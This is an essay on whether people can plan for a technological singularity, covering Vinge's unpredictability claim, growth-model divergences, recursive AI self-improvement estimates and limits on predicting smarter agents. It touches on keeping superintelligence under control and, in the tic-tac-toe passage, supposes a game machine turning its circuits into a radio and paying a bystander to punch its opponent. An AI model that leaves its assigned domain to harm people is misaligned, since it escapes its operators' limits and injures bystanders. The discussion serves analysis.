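# Can one plan for a technological singularity that present models cannot describe?

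## Vinge's claim and the argument that preparation is pointless

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its present meaning. He claimed that once such minds exist and drive events, the models people use to think about the future will fail. In his sense of the word, neither progress nor anything else has to become infinite.

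To prepare is to choose one course of action because it seems likely to turn out better than the alternatives. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, then nobody seems to have a reason to prepare in one way rather than another, or to prepare at all. Vinge himself did not act as though he accepted that conclusion, but the flaw in the reasoning is not easy to identify.

### Origins

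In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology. Ulam wrote that technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

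The superhuman part came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century.

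Vinge reached the idea through fiction. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, describes three stories that Vinge wrote between 1984 and 1986, in which a few people spend a stretch of history sealed off from time and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. From the record left behind, they learn that innovations that once took years had begun to arrive within months and then days, until the record stopped. Vinge's characters describe the event as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and add that the new models lie beyond human intelligence. The argument against planning depends mostly on this added claim. Scientists replace old models fairly often without making planning impossible, so a change of models threatens planning only if no human could build or follow the new ones.

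In the 1993 essay, first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection can test an adaptation only by letting animals live or die with it, whereas humans can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines able to run such simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

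Vinge believed that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effect, because they had to tell specific stories about what technology might do. They began to sense "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist can describe a ship faster than any that exists much more easily than the plans of a character cleverer than the novelist. Vinge later said writers face this problem whenever they consider creating intelligences greater than their own.

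Yet the same essay contains advice. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that someone will want, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. But he wrote that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in less harmful ways. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and conceded that the right nudge may not be clear. This advice makes sense only if the wall is not completely opaque.

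### Three schools

The word soon acquired other meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine in the literature, from accelerating growth to the moment when growth starts to slow, and remarked that Vinge's essay mixes several. He listed Vinge under "prediction horizon", the view that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Few if any people defended the idea that progress becomes infinite in finite time, though Sandberg thought people had been misled by the word "singularity" into dismissing the whole subject as unphysical.

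Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already proposed a simpler division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought and separated each school's modest "core" claim from its "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
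| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do one must be as smart as it is, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

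Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it requires outguessing superhuman minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, on which progress outpaces the old curve once those minds do the research. The two strong claims also conflict with each other, as the table shows. Anyone who says that a feedback loop will continue until it produces superintelligence has predicted something about what smarter-than-human minds will do, which would be impossible if the future were absolutely unpredictable.

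The event horizon school is the most relevant to the question of preparation. Its strong claim, called *strong unpredictability* here, is that nobody can have any useful knowledge of the post-singularity world beforehand. Its core claim, *weak unpredictability*, is that this world is harder to understand in advance than earlier futures were, but can still be studied. Vinge wrote sentences that fit each claim, and in 1998 a group of his readers pressed him to choose between them.

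### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* because he had found that conversations about the singularity were too broad to test any one part of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

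The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by separating the concept into three claims. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast, and "superintelligence" is the claim that minds beyond the human level will come into existence. Bostrom pointed out that the third claim, "unpredictability", asserts both that we lack knowledge of the post-singularity world and that we cannot now obtain it. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. For example, superintelligence might arrive and progress might turn vertical, with results roughly as somebody had foreseen, and it was unclear whether that would count as a singularity. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling to avoid misunderstandings.

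He then argued that someone convinced of this radical form of unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. Bostrom did not accept the radical form. In the comment, which Roman Yampolskiy quotes at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he said he was "not at all sure" that unpredictability would hold, and he named a few things he thought were foreseeable, including expansion into space. He needed those examples because a belief can make planning pointless and still be true, although that consequence is a reason to check the belief carefully.

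Hanson objected on different grounds. He argued that a mind capable of human-level abstraction could understand higher minds at least in outline. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept capable people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying.

In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". That is weak unpredictability, and in his replies to the commentators Vinge described this mild form as still very credible. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about comprehension, but his intuition still made him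 support the strong version. Over the previous five or ten years, a more level-headed picture had also come to seem increasingly plausible to him, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition supplied by everything beneath it.

So by its author's own account, the strong claim rested on an intuition that he had come to find less compelling. That is a weak basis for telling people that nothing they do to prepare is better than anything else.

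Vinge's contributions to the exchange support the same conclusion, though less decisively than it first appears. In the open discussion, from which a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) survives, he divided the possibilities "for planning purposes" into no singularity, a hard (very fast) takeoff and a soft (gradual) one. He ranked some scenarios by likelihood, putting first a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems, and second no singularity at all because software complexity defeats its designers. He also proposed symptoms to watch for, such as lasting technological unemployment. A defender of strong unpredictability could accept all of this, since it concerns whether and how fast the singularity comes and doesn't describe the world after it. Such a defender would find it harder to accept Vinge's remark that, if the takeoff is soft, speculating about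 what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death". The speculation could only be that important if it can inform what people do.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that a billion years of further progress might produce superhuman minds and a world we cannot picture. Vinge was suggesting that such minds would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Later that month, Hanson lost patience and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come when superhumans do.

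Vinge distinguished the singularity from earlier technological change. Some participants preferred the word "horizon", since people who became smarter themselves would see it recede as they approached. He resisted the word because it suggested past technological horizons, to which the human mind's innate flexibility had let people adapt. He expected a greater kind of change, closer to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

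### What a choice requires

Whether unpredictability defeats planning depends on what planning needs, and decision theory has a standard way of describing this. For example, a fruit grower must decide this evening whether to cover her trees. Her *acts* are covering them and leaving them bare. The *states* of the world that she does not control are frost and no frost. Each combination of act and state gives an *outcome*, and a *utility* is a number for how good that outcome is. If the crop is worth 100, frost destroys an uncovered crop, and covering costs 10, she ends with 90 in any weather if she covers the trees, but if she leaves them bare she ends with 100 without frost and nothing with it.

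To choose, she needs a *probability* for frost. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

With a 20 per cent chance of frost, leaving the trees bare has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Covering them has an expected utility of 90, so she should cover them. When an act influences which state comes about, as preparation for a singularity would have to, the formula uses the probability of the state given the act.

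In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known or measurable, from *uncertainty*, where they are not. The grower faces risk if she has fifty years of local weather records, and uncertainty if she has just moved to a valley where nobody kept any. She can still decide what to do under uncertainty. Covering the trees is the better choice whenever the chance of frost exceeds one in ten, so she only needs to judge whether it does, and she may be able to do that by looking at the sky.

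Strong unpredictability is worse than Knight's uncertainty. The grower without records still knows what frost is and what it does to fruit. In a 1998 mailing-list thread, *Re: The Singularity*, one contributor pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, and that Vinge's worry was different, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". A planner in that position could not list the states or the outcomes, let alone put numbers on them. Philosophers call this condition *unawareness*, meaning that someone has not thought of a possibility, as opposed to having thought of it and judged it unlikely.

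### The argument for futility

Put Vinge's claim together with Bostrom's observation about action, and the case against preparation runs roughly as follows:

1. After the singularity, minds far more capable than any human's, and the ideas those minds have, will determine most of what happens.
2. Present models of the future assume human minds and existing ideas, so they fail at that point.
3. Nobody can foresee what a smarter agent will do, or foresee the content of an idea that no one has yet had.
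4. Therefore nobody can list the possible outcomes of the singularity or weigh them by probability and value.
5. One act is more rational than another only if the person choosing has some ground for expecting better outcomes from it.
6. Therefore no preparation for the singularity is more rational than any other, or than none.

The argument requires the stronger senses of "fail" and "foresee". If models yield no information at all, and we can foresee nothing about smarter agents, then we cannot weigh the outcomes and the conclusion follows, at least for the part of an act's value that lies beyond the singularity. But the usual support for these premises establishes much less. For instance, nobody can name a chess program's next move without playing at its level, but this shows only that its moves are unpredictable. Yampolskiy, who defends unpredictability as an impossibility result, defines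 it as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take. He explicitly says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

Hal Finney, a contributor to the 1998 discussion, made a similar point about the popular comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. A butterfly does not understand human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid. That is a fairly good model for its purposes, since people sometimes catch butterflies. Finney inferred that humans might likewise draw simple, useful conclusions about posthumans while understanding almost nothing about their mental lives. The analogy is loose, because butterflies evolved their responses to large animals over a very long time, while humans have no experience with superintelligence. Still, it shows that a creature can predict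 something relevant to its survival about another creature it does not understand.

The argument therefore fails at its fourth line if unpredictability is only weak, as a simple example shows. Suppose preparation uses up 5 units of value, a catastrophe would destroy 1,000, and preparing lowers the probability of catastrophe by an amount *d*. Preparing is then worthwhile when 1,000 × *d* is greater than 5, or when *d* exceeds half a percentage point. Someone whose models have become very poor might be able to say only that *d* lies somewhere between 1 and 10 percentage points, but preparing is worthwhile throughout that range. To block this reasoning, one has to hold that there is no reason to think *d* is positive rather than negative for any preparation anyone could propose, and not merely that *d* is vague.

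That may well be true of some preparations. If the best estimate is that a measure would change the risk by anything from minus 2 to plus 5 points, the calculation can't settle whether to adopt it, and it is easy to think of interventions in AI development like this. The calculation also omits outcomes nobody has thought of, so it assumes that they don't weigh heavily against preparing, which a critic can challenge case by case. Weak unpredictability therefore leaves only some choices unsettled, while the argument for futility requires all of them to be.

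Another difficulty for strong unpredictability is that the argument's own first premise, about who will be in charge after the singularity, looks like knowledge of the post-singularity world. A defender can reply that this is the only thing anyone can know, apart from what follows from the definition of superintelligence, but must then explain why the exceptions stop there. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* adds another possible exception: people can expect the changes to be profound without knowing what the new ideas and intentions will be, and that expectation is already a reason for urgency.

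The strong claim also does not justify pressing ahead. Brand noticed that once people treat the decades beyond an imagined event horizon as unknowable, they begin to glorify speed and to describe conduct they would once have called reckless as "swift and decisive action". But if nothing beyond the horizon can be known, there is no more reason to hurry than to be cautious, and no more basis for hope about the post-singularity world than for fear. Brand assumed that humanity would somehow dodge or finesse the singularity, and he recommended warning about it early and starting to build in correctives.

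### Current usage

Recent writers mostly use "singularity" to mean growth and self-improvement, and say less about unpredictability. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. The quantity it considers is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, borrowed Vinge's imagery for a similar purpose. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), adding that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. In *Past the event horizon?*, Jeremy Kahn (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's intelligence explosion under the name of Vinge's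 school. He described a heated debate over whether anyone had reached that point. Fortune (2026) reported in July that new comments from Altman and Elon Musk had brought fresh attention to a term once associated mostly with science fiction. Altman said then that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

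## How growth models break down

Some growth equations reach infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so such an equation must stop describing the world by that date. Researchers have fitted equations of this kind to world population and economic output, and economists now use closely related ones to study AI systems that help build better AI systems.

### How a quantity can reach infinity

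Suppose the amount that a quantity *y* gains each year depends on how large it already is:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing by *y* gives the proportional growth rate, a·y^b. If *b* is zero, this rate is *a* for every value of *y*, and the solution is the exponential y(t) = y0·e^(at), where y0 is the starting value. Exponential growth has no upper limit, but *y* is finite at every time *t*.

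If *b* is greater than zero, growth speeds up as *y* gets larger. To solve the equation, put everything involving *y* on one side, y^(−1−b) dy = a dt, and integrate from the start to time *t*. This gives (y0^(−b) − y^(−b))/b = a·t, and hence

y(t) = [y0^(−b) − a·b·t]^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks as time passes, and *y* becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

t* = 1/(a·b·y0^b)

Since a·y0^b is the growth rate at the start, the time until *y* diverges is 1 divided by the product of *b* and the initial growth rate. With *b* = 1 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, it is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years because each takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth from the same start would have multiplied *y* by only about 2.7. A smaller positive *b* lengthens the time (to 500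 years if *b* is 0.1), but *y* still diverges. Mathematicians call the point where *y* diverges a singularity and growth of this kind hyperbolic.

### The 2026 population formula

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* that gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbolic equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, as Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. They had a reason for expecting *b* to be positive. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food, but humans communicate, so a larger population may cooperate more effectively against nature. The best fit put *b* very close to 1:

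N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the authors were joking. The table gives the formula's values for the middle of each year beside rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
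|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

For the start of October 2026, six weeks before its predicted singularity, the formula gives a world population of more than a trillion. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

The formula worked well for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that world population was still ahead of the formula's prediction, and Willms found the same in 1994. On the rounded figures used here, the two curves cross at about that time. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the formula against the data, dates the departure from the formula to around 2000. But *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the change to about 1963, when population growth began to decelerate. These dates differ mainly because some refer to the size of the population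 and others to its growth rate. Roodman puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 per cent, in 1968. It has since fallen by half, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. So the process had changed some 25 years before the totals fell behind the curve. A good match between a model and the latest data is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the data record only levels, not growth rates.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a limit on resources. Resources would have limited population growth eventually, but they don't seem to be what slowed it. Roodman notes that women in most of the world are having fewer children while material standards of living rise. For most of history, better farming techniques ultimately led to more people. In the last century or so they have increasingly made people richer instead, and a formula whose only variable is population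 cannot represent that.

### Longer histories of growth

Michael Kremer (1993) extended the population approach to a million years. His model assumed that a larger population has more ideas and that better technology supports a larger population. Together these assumptions make the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people, which is the case *b* = 1. Robin Hanson (2000) described economic output over a similarly long period as a sequence of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. No single mode diverges. Much the same history therefore supports both Hanson's description, which suggests another jump to a faster but finite growth rate, and the smooth hyperbola, which gives a date when the modeled quantity becomes infinite.

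*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted hyperbolic curves to the years 1 to 1973 CE and found that output had grown roughly with the square of population. Roodman's study, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went further back and treated randomness more carefully. His series for gross world product, the total output of the world economy, starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The early figures are rough, but people lived so near subsistence before 1800 that estimating output mostly means estimating population.

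Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that each run of the model produces a different history, with its own equivalents of the Black Death. In one of the first twenty runs, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE. He hoped randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Instead, in runs starting from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is 1 in 10^69.

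That last number is unpersuasive because it accounts for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit but assumes that the equation has the right form, which is in doubt. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four observations since 1990 were low relative to its predictions. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the equation can easily accommodate, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

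Still, Roodman's equation has a basis in economic theory. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth settles at a steady rate, but only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman instead has the economy invest in technology as it does in everything else. His example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. If investment doubles all four in a generation, output quadruples, because there are twice the inputs and each yields twice as much. The larger output allows larger additions, so in the next generation all four triple and output rises ninefold, to 36.

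Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand. He attributes the change to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, new ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow steadily just to keep economic growth steady. Growth can accelerate if extra output also leads to extra people, but that link has weakened.

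In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to start accelerating again. For him, the key question was whether information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labor. If it can, the economy can grow as fast as its computers improve, but if the two complement each other, the slower-growing input limits total growth. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, lists six tests he derived, including whether productivity growth is speeding up (it was slowing) and whether capital's share of income is heading for 100 per cent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which in the summary's interpretation means not before 2100. His tests are useful because they could have shown that it was near. But they examine the whole economy, and feedback inside a few AI laboratories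 could become strong before it showed up in national statistics.

### When AI improves AI

Rising output no longer makes parents want more children, but a company that has AI researchers can run more copies of them. AI could therefore allow rising output to increase the number of researchers again, without the wait for a new generation to grow up.

Whether the resulting loop accelerates depends on the returns from each improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared three cases. If each improvement makes the next one much harder, progress stalls even with millions of artificial geniuses at work. If returns are moderate, AI raises economic growth gradually, perhaps until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double, as Hanson had predicted. If returns are high and quick, an AI could improve very fast by reinvesting its gains in its own software,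 without waiting for new chip factories.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied this question with a returns parameter, *r*. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and let *E* be the cumulative effort so far. Software efficiency is then proportional to E^r. Better software also makes the AI researchers more productive in the same proportion, so the effort added each year is proportional to efficiency:

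dE/dt = a·E^r

This is the equation from the start of the section, with 1 + b = *r*. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before, and the equation diverges. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

The assumptions matter as much as *r* does. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, judged from past progress that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible workarounds for two bottlenecks: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power. They concluded only that a runaway loop could happen, not that it will.

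A bottleneck can also end an acceleration that is already under way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process accounts for half of the computing cost, then even making the AI-improved one free would only halve the total. Self-improvement may accelerate on its own for a while, then stall until AI starts improving the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments or of human judgment could have the same effect. But better AI also brings in revenue to buy more chips and data, which may relieve some of these shortages.

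Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop is strong enough today. They ask whether AI progress would speed up with human labor and computing power held constant. For this they need three numbers:

- The return to research, which is *r* again. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
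- The response of research effort to capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort, so each point on the index must add about 15 per cent to that effort. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic more recently reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the loop would need.

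This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on engineering tasks is normally larger than the gain in research as a whole. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and they expect the return to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else roughly doubles *r* and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the reported gain would already exceed. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. "Not yet" seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a modest change in one poorly measured number would reverse it.

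Even a loop that passed the threshold might accelerate progress on only some tasks. Performance may improve rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but not on messier work. Software efficiency could then rise sharply without economic growth accelerating, and Nordhaus's tests would register little.

### What follows from a divergence

The safest conclusion to draw from a model that reaches infinity is that the model has a limited range. Population and output can't be infinite, so something the equation omits must become important. Roodman suggests the time that innovations take to spread. If growth happens in steps rather than continuously, the numbers get very large but stay finite. A model must fail by the date it reaches infinity, but it can fail earlier. The population formula failed more than thirty years before that date, when fewer than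 6 billion people were alive, a number that didn't look impossible.

Concluding that growth will be very fast also requires the feedback to keep working until close to the predicted date, and the population feedback didn't. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. If the feedback does hold, growth could still be very fast without becoming infinite. His fitted curve has world output reaching $500 trillion by 2037, ten times its 2007 level. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring the feedback. The 15 per cent threshold, though uncertain, is more useful for this than the year 2047 because laboratories could collect the data to check it.

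A growth model's breakdown doesn't imply that the future is unknowable. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking bricks of uranium and graphite. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. The reaction levels off if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated in advance that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods, and when he ordered the last withdrawal, he announced that the recorded neutron level would keep climbing without leveling off. Neutron levels then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

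Anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings, which had flattened out after each adjustment, would have gotten this wrong. Fermi got it right because he understood neutrons, including that a small fraction of them emerge late. That delay is why the doubling took minutes. Without it, doubling at the same *k* would have taken a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly so well, and he doesn't expect comparable precision about AI. But prediction in that case is limited by ignorance of the mechanism, which research can reduce and which a bend in the curve does not make permanent.

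In the physics behind the metaphor, the failure of a theory is different from a limit on observation. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a black hole has both a singularity and an event horizon. At the singularity, quantities such as the curvature of spacetime grow without limit, and most physicists take this to mean that a better theory must replace general relativity there. The event horizon is a boundary, and no signal from behind it can reach an outside observer. At the horizon of a large black hole, curvature is mild and the equations work normally. The outside observer can therefore calculate a good deal about what happens to someone who falls in, even though no news of them will arrive after they cross the horizon.

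Physicists also learned to be wary of infinities in their equations. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in its usual coordinates, has a term that becomes infinite at the horizon. The infinity comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears in others, though it looked like a physical breakdown.

Vinge's own account of the metaphor fits a mathematical singularity better than a horizon. In his 1998 replies, he traced it to general relativity and mathematical modelling, and to the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. Needing a different model is not in itself a reason to stop planning. Vinge added that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he wanted to convey, but no growth curve can establish one. The equations in this section have variables for people, output, software and research effort, but none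 for what a mind smarter than a human would choose to do. Any argument for a horizon has to rest on the difficulty of predicting such a mind.

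## Predicting an agent smarter than oneself

Vinge met this difficulty as a writer. He never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and related subjects.

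The argument that planning is futile depends on a general version of Campbell's remark, that nobody can foresee what a smarter agent will do. There is a short proof of something close to this for the agent's exact actions. But planners usually care more about results, which are sometimes easier to predict than the actions that produce them.

### The copying argument

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. An amateur who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves and would therefore play as well as Deep Blue. No amateur plays that well, so no amateur can predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

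Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. This means they cannot predict every move, though anyone can predict many of them. For example, a beginner can name Deep Blue's next move when it has only one legal move or has to retake a queen. The principle requires only that the beginner be wrong often enough, in important enough positions, to account for the difference in strength.

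The proof also depends on several conditions, one of which is that the domain is rich. Tic-tac-toe isn't. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a person who knows the basic strategies can always hold a perfect machine player to a draw. That person also knows in advance that the machine will choose one of the few moves that don't lose. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only while the machine stays inside the game. If it can turn some of its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it is playing in a much richer domain.

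Another condition is that the predictor and the agent have comparable time. A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether one could get Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations on paper. In principle one could, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Smaller differences in speed are easier to make up. A novelist can spend a month on a deduction that the detective in the story makes instantly, which is one reason Campbell's verdict was too harsh on fiction.

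The claim about chess programs also assumes that the predictor doesn't run the program. An amateur with a second copy can predict the program's move by letting the copy choose one, provided the program doesn't choose at random. Arbital therefore restricts the claim to prediction "without machine aid".

The proof also relies on the fact that anyone who can name a chess move can make it, which isn't true of most actions outside chess. A spectator may correctly predict that a surgeon will replace a heart valve without being able to replace one. The copying argument therefore applies only to descriptions detailed enough to act on. Someone can predict that a superintelligence will build better computers without being able to build them.

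Unpredictability isn't a sign of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that a program may surprise humans by searching possibilities they handle badly, yet be less competent than they are overall.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy applied the copying argument to superintelligence in general. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

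This version drops the conditions about a rich domain and limited time. Leaving out the rich domain does little harm, because a superintelligence would act in the real world, which is about as rich as a domain can be. Leaving out the time limit matters more, because without one, equal decisions don't imply equal intelligence. Someone who needs a thousand years to work out what a machine decided in a second has predicted the decision accurately, but isn't as smart as the machine in any useful sense.

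Even with that repair, the proof only rules out accurate prediction of *all* the decisions, so Yampolskiy can still allow for statistical prediction. He cites a physics result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes for which the only known way to find out the exact details is to run them. They found that some of these processes are still predictable at a coarser level of description.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although safer AI remains possible. The impossibility doesn't follow from the copying argument. A chess program that checks each move against the rules will never make an illegal move, and its programmer can be sure of this without being able to predict its moves. Safety is much harder to define than legality in chess, and perfect safety may well be out of reach, but showing that would take a different argument.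 He also mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. But designers need a guarantee about only one program, and they can choose one that is easier to prove things about.

### Confidence about results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess Kasparov's next move, he would name the move that looked best to him, and he would do the same for Mr. G in that position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his guess about any single move, but it does make him think Kasparov is more likely to win the game.

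For chess, the Elo rating system can put numbers on such a belief. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player becomes more confident of losing, without getting any better at saying how it will happen. The formula requires no understanding of the moves at all, only a record of past results.

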